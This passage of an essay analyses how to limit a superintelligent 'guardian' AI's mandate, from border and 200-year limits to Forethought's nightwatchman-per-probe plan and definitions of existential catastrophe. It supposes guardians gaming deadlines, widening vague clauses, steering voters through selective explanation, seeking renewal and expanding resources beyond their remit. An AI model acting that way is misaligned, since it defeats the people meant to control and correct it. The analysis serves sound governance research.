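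A limit on where the guardian may act looks like the best of these, because it keeps the guardian out of space without making it ignore what happens there. The limit would work while settlers needed parts from Earth, which may well be most of the 200 years, but it would fail once they could make their own chips. It would also give anyone who resented the guardian a good reason to emigrate, so the first self-sufficient settlement might contain unusually many people with something to hide.

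A drafter could answer by moving the border out to Neptune. The guardian could still supervise its machines at that distance, and other stars would stay off limits. The border should be a fixed distance, because if it were defined as "wherever people live", every ship of emigrants would enlarge the guardian's territory.

A limit on where the guardian acts must also cover its intermediate steps, including the search for better tools. In *Limited AGI*, Yudkowsky prefers an AI that never runs a dangerous search to one that runs it and has to come up with the right answer. By that standard, the guardian should never draw up plans for mining the asteroid belt, even plans it would go on to reject. He warns that this is hard to arrange, because more power is useful at so many points in a plan that designers would have to block the pursuit of it nearly everywhere.

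### For 200 years only

A time limit removes slow-building natural risks from the mandate, and it also limits distance. If the guardian has T years left and sends out a probe at a fraction v of the speed of light, the furthest star it can hear back from before its term ends is T × v/(1 + v) light-years away, because the remaining time must cover both the probe's trip and the faster radio reply.

| Speed of the probe | Launch in year 0 | Launch in year 50 |
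|---|---|---|
| Speed of light (the upper limit) | 100 light-years | 75 light-years |
| Half the speed of light | 67 light-years | 50 light-years |
| A tenth | 18 light-years | 14 light-years |
| A hundredth | 2 light-years | 1.5 light-years |

At a hundredth of the speed of light, the probe could not report from even the nearest star, 4.2 light-years away, before the term ends. The useful range is shorter still, since news that arrives on the guardian's last day is of no use to it. The guardian could also ignore aliens more than 200 light-years away unless they are already travelling, because any who set out today would arrive after the term ends.

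The time limit fails if probes keep running after the term ends. A probe that reached the nearest star in year 42 and built a factory there would still be running in year 201, with no guardian to oversee it. A switch-off signal to a probe 18 light-years away would have to leave Earth by year 182 to arrive by year 200. It would be safer to build a shutdown timer into every probe and every copy it makes, and to count any machine that runs past its shutdown time as a breach of the mandate.

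A deadline doesn't limit effort, either. Arbital's *Task (AI goal)* gives the example of the enchanted broomstick in Disney's version of "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", which must fill a cauldron with water. Suppose it has to finish by one o'clock. Although the goal covers only one cauldron and one morning, the broomstick doubts its success, as Bostrom's paperclip maker does, so it keeps adding buckets and floods the workshop. The entry suggests a 95 per cent threshold, so that the broomstick doesn't always have a reason to do more, but it could still flood the workshop because nothing forbids excess.

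The most serious flaw in a plain time limit is that the guardian's goal covers nothing after the limit. If the goal ended at one o'clock, the guardian could destroy the world at two. If it cared only about the next 200 years, it would count postponing a plague from year 190 to year 201 as a success. It might lock every dangerous pathogen in a vault that only it can keep shut, then stop operating when the 200 years end.

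It would help to date a catastrophe as Ord does, to the point of no return, when humanity loses its future, which may come long before anyone dies. For an asteroid, that is the last day on which people could launch a mission to deflect it. If the mandate used this rule, the guardian would have to prevent any listed catastrophe that became unavoidable during its term, and the vault would count as a failure on the day it became impossible to secure without the guardian. The drawback is that the guardian would have to consider the years after it leaves.

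At the end of its term, Goertzel's AI Nanny would give up control to a more intelligent AI, not to people, and he doesn't specify that AI's mandate. If the successor had an open list of catastrophes to prevent and no end date, the argument for expansion would apply once the 200 years were over. A fixed term can also be too long. Goertzel considers the chance that people solve the hard problems after 20 years and then have to wait another 180, and he recommends patience. He replies "Oops" to the worry that someone might spot a fatal flaw just after the launch, when nobody could undo it. Both problems would be smaller if 200 years were a maximum and people could end the term early.

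### Five cases

In year 10, an astronomer finds an asteroid that will hit Earth in year 150. Asteroids aren't human-made, so under the named-threat mandate the guardian does nothing. If the asteroid is large, doing nothing is plainly wrong, because people may not be able to move it without help. But they have 140 years to ask for that help. Governments could vote to give the guardian the one extra task of moving this asteroid, with a budget and a completion date, so the guardian wouldn't need to decide for itself.

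The answer is the same for a natural pandemic, but there is much less time. That answer is tolerable if hospitals and vaccine makers can cope, as they have with every pandemic so far, at least in the sense that humanity survived. But the guardian's authority depends on whether somebody made the virus, and it may take years to find out. Scientists and intelligence agencies were still arguing about the origin of COVID-19 long after the outbreak. A guardian that waited for proof would be useless against an engineered virus, while one that assumed the virus was engineered would end up managing natural pandemics too. It would be better to define the pandemics the mandate covers by how fast they spread and how many people they kill, whatever their origin. A small panel of people, appointed beforehand by governments, could then let the guardian act within a day, and the permission could lapse after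 90 days unless a larger body renewed it.

An engineered pandemic is the case the mandate was written for, and the guardian may act at once. The only open question is how early it may step in. It can clearly seize a finished virus, but it may not have the authority to screen everybody's orders for synthetic DNA. People should settle that before they switch the guardian on, because afterwards it will have an interest in the answer.

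The physics experiment on Mars is harder to judge. Suppose settlers want to build a particle collider that somebody fears could destroy both planets. On a strict reading the guardian has no say, because the danger starts on Mars and may not be on the list. That is probably the right result for ordinary colliders, because cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, cause similar collisions naturally. *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* estimates that nature would trigger such disasters at least 1,000 times as often as colliders would. It also gives evidence that natural ones happen less than once in a billion years, which puts the risk from colliders below one in a trillion per year.

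Even odds that small imply some expected deaths. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* recommends multiplying such odds by the number of people who would die. On that measure, a reassuring-looking bound for one American collider allowed for up to 120 expected deaths over ten years. The one-in-a-trillion bound gives about 1.6 expected deaths over the guardian's whole term, at today's population. An experiment that created conditions with no natural counterpart would have no such bound, and the mandate's answer could then be badly wrong. A disaster that spread from Mars at nearly the speed of light would reach Earth in 3 to 22 minutes, depending on where the planets were, so somebody has to decide whether to allow the experiment before the machine is switched on. A collider takes years to build, which leaves time for people on both planets to review the plan. The guardian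 could do the calculations for that review without having the power to forbid anything.

Finally, suppose that a probe of unknown origin passes Neptune on its way in. The guardian may have authority over it if people built it, but not if aliens did. To find out, the guardian would need to examine the probe closely, and sending a spacecraft to do that is already a step into space. The wording of the mandate may not make this clearer. MichaelA notes that Ord classifies aliens under "other" human-made risks, so a mandate that copied Ord's headings would cover aliens by accident.

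How much people can decide depends on the probe's speed. At 30 kilometres a second, it would take nearly five years to get from Neptune's orbit to Earth, which is long enough for a vote. At a tenth of the speed of light, it would take about 40 hours, so the mandate needs a rule written in advance. Perhaps the guardian may watch the probe with instruments it already has in place and defend Earth if the probe attacks, but may not chase it.

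### Ways to reopen the list

The obvious way to cover unforeseen threats is to end the list with "any other human-made danger of similar gravity". Courts often read such phrases narrowly, as covering only things of the same kind as those named. But a guardian would interpret the clause itself, and a superintelligence could find a respectable argument that almost anything resembles an engineered plague. The clause is still worth having, given Ord's 1 in 30 estimate for unforeseen human-made risks, but only for emergencies. It might apply only to dangers that could kill most people within a year, and end the guardian's authority after a few months unless people voted to keep it.

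Voters could also add entries themselves. This keeps the decision with humans, but Arbital's entry on task-directed AI warns of a continuing temptation for whoever gives the orders. A majority that controlled the additions might list its political opponents as a danger. The guardian would probably be the voters' best source of information about each proposed threat, so it could lengthen the list without lying, by choosing which dangers to explain well. Entries would also tend to accumulate, since few politicians want to be blamed for removing a protection just before it was needed. An expiry date on each entry would help limit this accumulation, and a high threshold for additions would help prevent abuse by a majority.

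If a guardian may add any threat it predicts people would add, its list of threats is open-ended. In the discussion under the Arbital entry, one commenter argues that asking people about every medium- or long-term decision would quickly become impractical. He would rather have an AI that asks occasionally and otherwise acts on its prediction of what people would answer. Another replies that a powerful search might find a proposal that people would approve by mistake and that kills them. Goertzel's design contains a mild version of the open-list problem, because the AI Nanny must avoid what a strong majority would oppose if they knew about it in advance, and so has to guess what they would think.

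Renewal is the repair that most directly undoes the time limit. Goertzel suggests that a relaunched Nanny might have a more sophisticated condition for giving up control. But a guardian that plans for one renewal doubles its reach, because a probe travelling at a tenth of the speed of light could then report from 36 light-years away instead of 18. The people who vote on the renewal will never have lived without a guardian, and they may have lost the institutions that once did part of its work. For the limit to hold, the term should end by default, the guardian should give no advice on whether to renew it, and any new guardian should start without the old one's machines in space.

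### Ebola at the Security Council

Governments have already given a powerful body authority to act on threats they didn't define, and the range of threats it covers has grown. Article 39 of the United Nations Charter authorizes the Security Council to determine that a "threat to the peace" exists, which opens the way to sanctions and military force. The Charter doesn't define the phrase, which in 1945 mainly suggested armies. In September 2014, without any amendment to the Charter, the Council's Resolution 2177 declared the Ebola outbreak in West Africa a threat to international peace and security.

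The widening did little harm because the resolution had broad support and the Council's power was limited, not because of the wording. All fifteen members voted for the resolution, and more than 130 countries sponsored it. A decision of this kind needs nine votes, and any of the five permanent members can veto it. The Council has no army or hospitals of its own, so it could only call on other governments to send help and lift travel restrictions. The countries with the worst outbreaks wanted the help. The Council did not automatically treat COVID-19 the same way. In 2020, while the United States and China quarrelled, it took more than three months after the World Health Organization declared a pandemic to agree on a resolution, which used the weaker phrase "likely to endanger" peace and security.

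A guardian would face none of these checks unless somebody built them in. It has no rival members to outvote it, it can act before people finish debating, and it might not need anybody's help if it controlled as many robots as Goertzel's Nanny. People could supply the veto by voting on additions to the list, but the Council's dependence on others would be harder to copy. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* supports a large change of course for humanity but objects to one agent making the whole change, whether that agent is a person, an institution or an AI. It prefers results that many actors could bring about together.

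For a guardian, this could mean detecting threats and designing responses while others own the rockets, factories and laboratories. It could still conclude that it needs the asteroid belt, but it would have to persuade the owners to take it there. The arrangement would also slow its response to an emergency, such as an unknown probe passing Neptune and due to arrive in 40 hours, so the owners would have to agree beforehand on what they would launch.

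## Whether to forbid independent colonies or send a guardian with each

A guardian that stays on Earth can protect only the people who stay with it. Others may leave for the stars, and once their colonies can supply themselves, nobody on Earth can restrain them. Several writers now argue that their leaving could make humanity less safe, because a galaxy of independent colonies would contain a vast number of people able to start a disaster that spreads from star to star. The traditional view is that colonies make humanity safer, because a disaster on one planet can't kill the people on another. If the newer argument is right, a guardian that spread people among the stars to protect them would create the danger it exists to prevent.

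Extra settlements defend well against independent risks, such as asteroids, which strike one settlement at a time and leave survivors elsewhere, but not against shared risks, such as vacuum decay, which might destroy all the settlements together. If any settlement can set off a shared disaster, each new settlement makes it more likely that somebody will.

### A hundred billion centuries of risk in every century

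Jordan Stone made this case at length in June 2025 and returned to it in a February 2026 sequel. He looked for disasters that could destroy a civilization filling a galaxy. Most familiar disasters could not, since a volcano or a nuclear war stays on its planet and an exploding star reaches only its neighbours. The ones that could either spread by themselves or have no limit to their reach. They include vacuum decay, if anyone can trigger it, and armed spacecraft that copy themselves and hunt for inhabited stars. Stone also lists strange matter, a hypothetical substance that might convert ordinary matter on contact, and ideas so contagious and harmful that they bring down any society that hears them.

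All of this is speculative, as Stone says. He guesses that he has named fewer than half of the real dangers, and his estimate of the probability that such dangers exist and could destroy a galactic civilization varies from day to day between 20 and 70 per cent. He thinks they become nearly inevitable if space contains very many actors with different values and the power to cause them.

Toby Ord points out that if people settled 100 billion star systems, their civilization would go through 100 billion centuries of this kind of risk every century. Suppose each system had a one in a trillion chance per century of setting off a disaster that destroys them all. The chance of such a disaster would be about 10 per cent in one century and 63 per cent in ten. To keep the total risk below 1 per cent over a billion years, the average system's risk would have to stay below about one in 100 quintillion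 per century.

On the same figures, a little expansion can greatly improve safety. Suppose each settlement also has a 1 per cent chance per century of being wiped out by a local disaster, and humanity ends if local disasters destroy every settlement in the same century or if any settlement triggers a shared disaster.

| Settlements | All fail separately | At least one triggers a shared disaster | Total risk per century |
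|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 2 in a trillion | 1 in 10,000 |
| 6 | 1 in a trillion | 6 in a trillion | 7 in a trillion |
| 1 million | Practically zero | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
| 10 billion | Practically zero | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 100 billion | Practically zero | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |

On these invented figures, six settlements would be safest, and a civilization would need about 10 billion to be in as much danger as a single planet. Stone also expects the best number to lie somewhere in between. But a limit of six would be hard to keep, because each colony could found colonies of its own and nobody at home could stop it.

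The figure of 63 per cent also assumes that a shared disaster is possible. If every candidate is physically impossible, the chance is zero in each system and remains zero across 100 billion of them. Using Stone's range of 20 to 70 per cent for the probability that such a disaster is possible, the chance of one over ten centuries falls to between 13 and 44 per cent. However long the civilization lasted, the chance could never rise above the probability that the dangers are real, so the risk is still frightening but far from a near-certainty.

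Stone thinks one of the best reasons for comfort is that advanced civilizations might converge on similar values, or at least agree that nobody should risk destroying the universe. Colonies that all ran the same program would make the same choice, so the total chance of disaster would be close to either zero or one. A commenter on the 2025 essay argued that people will almost certainly build a superintelligence before they have an interstellar civilization, and that it will already control whatever they settle. Stone replied that the first mission might leave before then, and that he would prefer to avoid interstellar travel until someone has solved the problem. The commenter also assumes that somebody will have given the superintelligence authority over every colony, which is the decision in dispute.

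### Torres, Deudney and Ćirković

Before Stone raised concerns about physics, critics of settlement had worried about war. In a 2018 article in the journal *Futures*, the philosopher Émile Torres argued that colonists would diverge into many species with different minds and ideologies, and that no central government could police them across such distances. Each would have to fear a surprise attack with weapons far worse than ours. Torres concluded that people should delay settling space and perhaps never do it. The political scientist Daniel Deudney made a related case in his book *Dark Skies* (2020), much of which is about the Solar System. Technology that can steer an asteroid away from Earth can also steer one towards it, and he thought people should give up large-scale colonization for the foreseeable future.

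The astronomer Milan Ćirković answered Torres in the same journal. He agreed that any serious discussion of humanity's future in space should consider the risk of vast suffering, but he was not persuaded by the prediction of a war of all against all. He thought the greater danger was that people might take scepticism like Torres's too seriously and delay or prevent a flourishing future in space.

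Their disagreement depends largely on whether attack is easy between stars. An invader from 100 light-years away would need more than a century to arrive, would plan the attack using old information, and would meet defenders who could use a whole star's energy. Stone expects space to be defence-dominant, meaning that holding a place requires far fewer resources than capturing it. If so, Ćirković is probably right about war between stars. Deudney's worry about asteroids still applies, since distances within the Solar System are short, but those short distances also mean that a guardian at home could respond to the threat.

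A colony that nobody can attack may be just as dangerous as the colonies Torres fears, which would be able to attack each other. Yudkowsky objects to impregnable communities because nobody could stop the abuses inside them, and this objection applies equally to a star that nobody can conquer. The star's rulers could also run an experiment that endangers everybody.

### Fewer actors, weaker actors, or more similar ones

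Each of Stone's remedies removes one of the features that make disaster likely. People could limit the power of colonies by capping the resources each may own at an amount too small to cause a galactic disaster, which might be one star or a million, depending on the physics. Only an enforcer could own more, and it would stop anyone who exceeded the cap.

Several colonies could still pool their resources, so the enforcer would have to watch their communications and draw borders between them. Stone worries that this would conflict deeply with free will, and that the enforcer might become corrupt, drift from its purpose or cause the disaster itself. A cap also would not prevent dangers that need little energy, such as a destructive idea. If the colonies enforced the limit on each other instead, a few could decide it was silly and combine forces, and he expects this would happen often among billions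 of colonies.

A second approach would use distant stars without letting independent actors live there. Machines could harvest energy or do other useful work while all the people stayed near home. Stone doesn't raise a particular objection to these outposts, though their obvious drawback is that nobody gets to live in them. They also have a practical weakness, because a factory that must repair and copy itself for millions of years without instructions needs a good deal of judgement, and its builders would have to guarantee that none of the copies ever became an independent actor.

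People could also refuse to expand at all. This would remove the danger from distant colonies, but Stone doesn't consider it a serious permanent policy because it gives up nearly all the resources humanity might put to good use. He suggests people might instead expand into simulated worlds, run by machines, from which they couldn't affect anything outside. That depends on whether digital minds can be conscious. Stone thinks they can, while the philosopher David Pearce argues that they can't.

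To make colonies more alike, founders could put the same AI system in charge of each one and update it from a central location. Stone notes that this would create a single point of failure. He also quotes Jacob Watts's milder suggestion of equipping every colony with monitors that delete anything irrelevant and can only raise the alarm. An alarm is useful if somebody close by is able and willing to act on it, but not if the only people close by are the ones building the weapon.

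### A superintelligence with each probe

The most developed plan for putting both the alarm and the force in each colony is *A nightwatchman on every probe*, published on 26 August 2026 by Forethought, a research organisation that studies how to manage the arrival of very powerful AI. The title comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's "nightwatchman state", a government that does nothing but enforce contracts, protect property and defend its citizens.

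Forethought took the idea of a guardian from a supplement on space governance to the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026. The scenario describes a course its writers recommend, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. They believe that people can't avoid superintelligence altogether but can slow it down until the world is ready, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The supplement considers how people might later divide up the galaxies. To stop colonists from seizing what belongs to others, it suggests that every probe sent to settle another star should carry a "nightwatchman ASI" (artificial superintelligence). Forethought also credits earlier versions of the idea, including a forum comment in which Avi Parrack imagined a capable system whose restraint people could verify.

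A guardian would go with each probe because punishing aggressors doesn't work at these distances. If an aggressor conquered a galaxy, its neighbours might need millions of years to learn about it and prepare a response, and each would rather strengthen its own defences than spend resources on a war. Forethought cites Kevin Kohler's observation that empires have held together when messages took up to about three months, roughly the time a ship once needed to sail from England to Australia. A message to the nearest star takes about 17 times as long.

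Forethought wants guardians to prevent three harms: a race in which settlers waste the energy of whole stars to launch ever faster probes and claim territory first, galactic disasters of the kind Stone describes, and the creation of suffering on an astronomical scale.

Under the plan, nobody would launch a probe able to win such a race or trigger a galactic disaster until people had designed the guardian and thought carefully about its rules. Ideally they would wait until technology was close to its limits, so that they knew which dangers to guard against. Slow probes, and probes that can't copy themselves, could leave earlier. Forethought thinks it would be imprudent to send guardians afterwards, because a colony with a head start might outrun or overpower them.

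The head start matters more as speeds rise. If an unguarded probe left at half the speed of light and a guardian followed ten years later at 60 per cent, the guardian would catch up after 50 years. At 99 and 99.9 per cent, it would need about 1,100 years, and the probe could found many colonies on the way.

A long delay requires everyone capable of launching to agree to it. 80,000 Hours' *Space governance* warns that serious delays can require more international agreement than is feasible, because companies want to exploit a growing space industry and governments fear that their rivals will dominate space. It considers it more promising to decide early how to settle disputes, allocate property and restrict weapons. *AI 2040* assumes that two governments can hold back superintelligence for ten years. Holding back starships could take much longer and involve many more governments, and a single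 launch could undo the delay.

Once a probe has founded a colony, the guardian would keep a "decisive strategic advantage" there, meaning nobody could successfully challenge it. It would watch the growth of industry and make sure any new superintelligence was either loyal to it or unable to interfere. It would also let no probe leave without a copy of itself on board, so the guardians would spread as fast as the colonies.

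Within each system, the guardian would enforce three rules: respect property rights, do not destroy the universe, and do not create astronomical suffering. Otherwise the inhabitants could govern themselves as they liked. Forethought adds two optional jobs, enforcing voluntary contracts between people in different systems and perhaps collecting taxes to spend on public goods. Without contract enforcement, somebody on Earth who traded favours with somebody in the Andromeda galaxy might keep a bargain for two million years before learning that the other side had cheated.

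Legitimate authorities could change the code, for instance after a vote, and anyone who discovered a new way to destroy the universe could have the discovery passed to all the guardians. Distance would limit how democratic this could be in practice. A proposal from Earth would take about 75,000 years to reach the far side of our galaxy, the votes would take as long to return, and the result would take as long to go back out. One amendment would therefore take about 225,000 years. As the universe expands, the most distant settlements will eventually be unable to receive messages from home.

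### What could go wrong

Forethought acknowledges that the plan would lock in a set of rules, possibly forever, and that the rules might be bad. A code that is too broad or too hard to change could block moral and social progress, while dangerous people would be able to evade a code that is too narrow or rewrite one that is too easy to change. Forethought doesn't expect many updates about physical dangers, because it expects science to be nearly complete before the probes leave. Stone thinks more than half of those dangers may still be undiscovered, so the plan depends heavily on a delay long enough to find them.

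Property rights are the part of the code most likely to lock in something unfair, because a guardian that protects property also protects however people had divided the galaxies when it left. In *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality*, a critic on LessWrong objects to the scenario's epilogue, in which people can sell their claims to galaxies and the rich end up holding much of space. More resources allow more computation, which could support more years of conscious life, so someone with 1,000 galaxies might live about 1,000 times as long as someone with one.

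The critic would prohibit the sale of these shares, or allocate the nearest 1,000 light-years now and leave each further shell to a later civic process. The supplement's own ideas include a waiting period before anyone may sell and a gradual handover, with 10 per cent of resources distributed now, 10 per cent in a century and 10 per cent in a millennium. All of these would let people correct an early mistake. A guardian that no one could challenge, enforcing a single allocation, would prevent that even if it never exceeded its mandate.

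Identical guardians could also share a flaw, and since each is supreme in its own system, one bug could ruin every colony. Using different designs would help with that, but Forethought points out that each additional design is another chance for a flawed guardian to let its system destroy everybody else. If any design has a 1 per cent chance of a serious flaw, then using a single design means a 1 per cent chance that every colony has a flawed guardian. With ten designs, it is practically impossible that all are flawed, but the chance that at least one is flawed rises to nearly 10 per cent.

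Ten designs are therefore much safer than one if the flaw makes a guardian oppress its own colony, because most colonies would escape, but one design is safer if the flaw lets somebody trigger vacuum decay. A better arrangement might put three designs in every colony and let any two overrule the third. If their flaws were independent, the chance that at least two were flawed would be about 1 in 3,400. The real chance would be higher, because designers trained in the same tradition tend to make the same mistakes, and adding designs would not fix a mistake in the code they all enforce.

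Forethought asks for 100 per cent reliability, by which it means far fewer than one expected failure across all civilizations and the whole future. On the earlier figures, 100 billion systems would try to destroy the galaxy, or risk doing so by accident, about a million times in a billion years. The guardians would have to miss far fewer than one in a million of these threats. Backups and software mathematically proven correct might someday achieve that, but nobody has come close with a machine that must outwit inventive opponents for so long.

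Forethought thinks a guardian might also have to monitor every large industrial facility in its system, though it hopes that individuals could keep their privacy. How intrusive the monitoring becomes depends on which rule the guardian is enforcing. Launches are easy to notice, because a one-tonne probe moving at 99 per cent of the speed of light carries nearly as much energy as humanity now uses in a year. Suffering in digital minds would be much harder to detect, because a computer running happy people looks the same from a distance as one running tortured people. The guardian would therefore need to inspect what every large computer was doing. So the rule against astronomical suffering, which may be the easiest of the three to sympathize with, would probably require the most surveillance.

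Forethought says it would probably oppose its own plan if nobody could guarantee that the guardians would enforce only the narrow code. That guarantee would be hard to give. Engineers can already prove that some small programs do what their specifications require, but such a proof doesn't show that the specification captures what people intended. "Do not launch without a copy" could perhaps be written precisely, but "Do not create astronomical suffering" requires an account of which systems can suffer and how much. The supplement to *AI 2040* concedes that even superintelligences might have to reflect for some time before they could define the limits of torture and slavery. A guardian could therefore obey its code and still have broad discretion over what the code means.

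A time limit might reduce the damage from a bad code. Forethought suggests that the guardians could switch themselves off once people have settled every reachable star and the galaxies have drifted so far apart that nothing can travel between them. Vacuum decay in one galaxy could then never reach another. Forethought adds that most people might live in this later period, in which case only a small fraction would live under surveillance. It acknowledges that nobody would be left to prevent astronomical suffering after the switch-off.

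A further problem with the switch-off is that galaxies would be separated from each other, but the stars within each galaxy would not, because gravity holds them together. On the earlier figures, a galaxy with 100 billion independent systems would still face a 10 per cent chance of disaster every century, and could expect to last about 1,000 years after its guardians shut down. If shared disasters are possible, the long unsupervised future that Forethought hopes for would hardly happen. The guardians would have to stay on in any galaxy with many independent colonies, unless people first showed that nobody could trigger such a disaster.

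One commenter on a forum copy of *A nightwatchman on every probe* would rather experiment before anybody leaves the Solar System. People's resources would increase tenfold at a time, with a pause after each step to see what went wrong. The Sun emits about 20 trillion times as much power as humanity uses, which leaves room for 13 tenfold steps. Mistakes would happen where help is hours away instead of centuries. But people would learn little from the experiment about how colonies drift apart over 10,000 years, and a disaster like vacuum decay would leave nobody to learn from it.

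### Is this a narrow guardian?

The nightwatchman's mandate is a short, closed list of duties that apply everywhere and last for an extremely long time. Unlike under the survival mandate, a guardian travels only with settlers who have decided to go. If everyone stayed home, so would the guardians, and one that discovered a rich, empty system nearby would have no reason to take it.

A guardian sent with a colony would still need resources. To remain supreme, it would have to keep pace with the colony, which might eventually use most of a star's output. If defence took a tenth as many resources as attack, the guardians would need about 9 per cent of the total, equivalent to about 9 billion stars in a galaxy of 100 billion, though they might need far less if they stopped rivals early. Forethought doesn't estimate the amount. Anyone drafting the mandate would want to cap it, because a guardian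 allowed "enough to be unchallengeable" would calculate its own limit.

The optional tax is more worrying. Forethought's examples of galactic-scale public goods include scientific research and defence against aliens. A guardian that could tax every colony to pay for those would have a reason to build telescopes, laboratories and fortifications without end, much like a guardian with an open list. Leaving out the tax would make public goods hard to fund, but settlers could agree to pay for a particular telescope, and the guardian would then have no budget of its own to enlarge.

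An unguarded probe that escaped would be the hardest test of this plan. A guardian allowed only to watch its own system would have to let the probe go, and the probe's descendants could fill the galaxy with the colonies the plan was meant to prevent. A guardian allowed to pursue would have to be ready to follow the probe from star to star, and the surest way to contain it would be to reach every nearby star first. That would be ordinary expansion, by machines, into uninhabited systems. The drafter could allow pursuit of a specific probe and require the pursuers to dismantle themselves afterwards. Without such limits, a mandate to "prevent unguarded colonies" would lead the guardian to expand just as a mandate to "prevent extinction" would.

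## Whether failing to settle space is itself an existential catastrophe

A superintelligence charged with preventing existential catastrophe might expand into space even if it never found a threat there. If its definition of existential catastrophe includes humanity never leaving the Solar System, it would have to prevent that outcome even if humanity stayed peaceful and healthy.

### What "potential" covers

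Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) gave the term its broad meaning, which includes lost potential as well as extinction. His *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) specified that this potential is "for desirable future development". In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord shortened the definition to the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and deliberately left open how the futures available to people combine to make up that potential.

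According to IEET's *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk defined the term more narrowly on its website, as a threat to the existence of our entire species. A drafter who wrote only "prevent existential catastrophe" would therefore leave the guardian to choose between a definition that doesn't mention space and one that may require settling it.

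The simplest account of humanity's potential equates it with the best future that is still possible. Greaves (2023) rejects this account in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*. She imagines a global dictatorship with about a 1 per cent chance of falling. The takeover is plainly a catastrophe, but on this account humanity has lost no potential, because the best future remains possible. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, had already addressed this problem by defining an existential catastrophe as "an event which causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value". Expected value is the sum of the values of all possible futures, each multiplied by its probability. Greaves concludes that "potential", properly understood, is equivalent to expected value.

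These definitions agree about extinction and disagree about staying home:

| What happens | Extinction only | Bostrom (2013) | Cotton-Barratt and Ord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everybody dies | Catastrophe | Catastrophe | Catastrophe |
| People ban settlement beyond the Solar System, and nobody can ever repeal the ban | No | Catastrophe | Catastrophe |
| People could leave but never get round to it | No | Catastrophe, once nothing can put it right | Unclear, because no single event causes the loss |
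| People wait 200 years and then leave | No | No | No |

A civilization that could settle space but doesn't is hard to classify. Bostrom considers a civilization technologically mature once it could easily settle space, whether or not it does. If it then realizes only a small part of the value open to it and can't correct this, he calls the result a "flawed realization" and counts it as an existential catastrophe. A civilization that can still decide to settle space doesn't meet this definition, because it can still correct the shortfall.

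Greaves suggests that never settling space might not be an existential catastrophe, because it is a "non-event". The first self-sufficient settlement might be a "eucatastrophe", an event as good as a catastrophe is bad, even if its absence would not be a catastrophe. She adds that an event which made settlement much less likely could still count as one. A guardian that accepted her view could let people delay settlement for a million years, but feel bound to stop them from voting for the permanent restraint that Torres and Deudney recommend.

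### How much lies beyond Earth

The argument that humanity must expand into space to fulfil its potential rests on the number of lives that would be possible. Bostrom (2013) assumes that Earth could support a billion people at a time for another billion years, which allows about 10¹⁶ lives of normal length. For the reachable universe, he assumes that one planet per 1,000 stars could do the same, which gives at least 10³⁴ years of human life, or 10³² lives of a century each. On those figures, Earth could hold only one in 10¹⁶ of the possible lives. If the figure for the universe were a trillion times too high, Earth's share would still be only one in 10,000. Digital minds would make the gap far wider.

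Suppose humanity has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of settling the reachable universe. Settlement still contributes 10²⁹ expected lives, compared with 10¹⁶ for Earth, so a permanent ban would destroy nearly all the expected value. A treaty that halved the chance would destroy about half. Greaves thinks 50 per cent would be a reasonable threshold for "a large fraction", though she would also accept 90. With a threshold of 50 per cent, an ordinary political decision such as adopting that treaty could be an existential catastrophe.

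This assumes that people survive long enough to use the galaxies. The model in *Summary: High risk, low reward*, a forum post, discounts the value of each century by the chance that humanity has already gone extinct. If every century carried the 1 in 6 risk that Ord estimates for this one, humanity would last six centuries on average. Settlers travelling at a tenth of the speed of light could get 60 light-years in that time, so losing the distant galaxies would hardly matter because nobody would have reached them. This argument no longer holds if a guardian succeeds in preventing catastrophe, because a long future becomes likely and staying home then looks like a much bigger loss.

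### Lives lost each second, galaxies lost each year

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated how many potential lives are lost by delaying space settlement. The Virgo Supercluster, which includes our galaxy, has roughly 10¹³ stars. If 10 billion people could live around an average star, more than ten trillion potential lives are lost for every second that settling the supercluster is delayed. If computers could run human minds, the loss is about 10²⁹ lives per second.

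Bostrom nonetheless concludes that someone who wants as many worthwhile lives as possible should put safety before speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, while the delays that people can affect last for years or decades, so cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. A forum encyclopedia entry with the same title as his paper, *Astronomical waste*, notes that later writers usually use the phrase to mean the loss from failing to expand, whereas Bostrom meant the loss from expanding late.

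Ord reaches the same conclusion from the expansion of the universe. Nothing sent from here can ever reach galaxies beyond the cosmic event horizon, and galaxies keep crossing it. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, Ord (2021) calls the part we can still influence the "affectable universe", which contains about 20 billion galaxies. In *The Precipice*, Ord puts the annual loss at about one part in five billion, which would be about four galaxies.

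Delaying space settlement by 200 years would reduce what people could reach by only one part in 25 million, so the delay is worth accepting if it lowers the chance of ruining the whole project by more than 1 in 25 million. At the same rate, lowering that chance by one percentage point would justify waiting 50 million years.

Delay therefore doesn't breach the potential mandate, because a loss of one part in 25 million isn't a loss of most of humanity's potential. But a guardian with the slightly different mandate to "preserve as much of humanity's potential as possible" would count every galaxy that passed beyond the horizon as a failure. If that mandate had no cost term, the guardian would have a reason to launch as soon as it could do so safely.

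### Expansion as a means and as an end

A guardian with the survival mandate has reason to settle other stars only if that makes extinction less likely. It might even keep everybody at home. If one disaster could strike many settlements, the safest policy could be to allow a handful and permanently ban more. A guardian with the potential mandate would regard that ban as an existential catastrophe. Both mandates call for preventing large asteroid impacts, but they could require opposite policies on settlement.

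The potential mandate can make expansion an end in itself, on a very large scale. If most of the possible value lies in 20 billion galaxies, settling only the Solar System, or even the whole Milky Way, wouldn't save most of it. In his 2013 paper, Bostrom hopes to put humanity on a track to "garner most of the attainable cosmic resources and put them to near-optimal use". Stone similarly dismissed staying in the Solar System as a permanent policy.

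That paper also proposes a rule called "maxipok", which is to maximize the probability of an outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. This is very nearly the potential mandate, but Bostrom offers it as a rule of thumb for people deciding where to direct their altruism, and says there are clearly other moral ends. A guardian would have it as its only rule and would have the power to carry it out.

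### Who benefits from a settled galaxy

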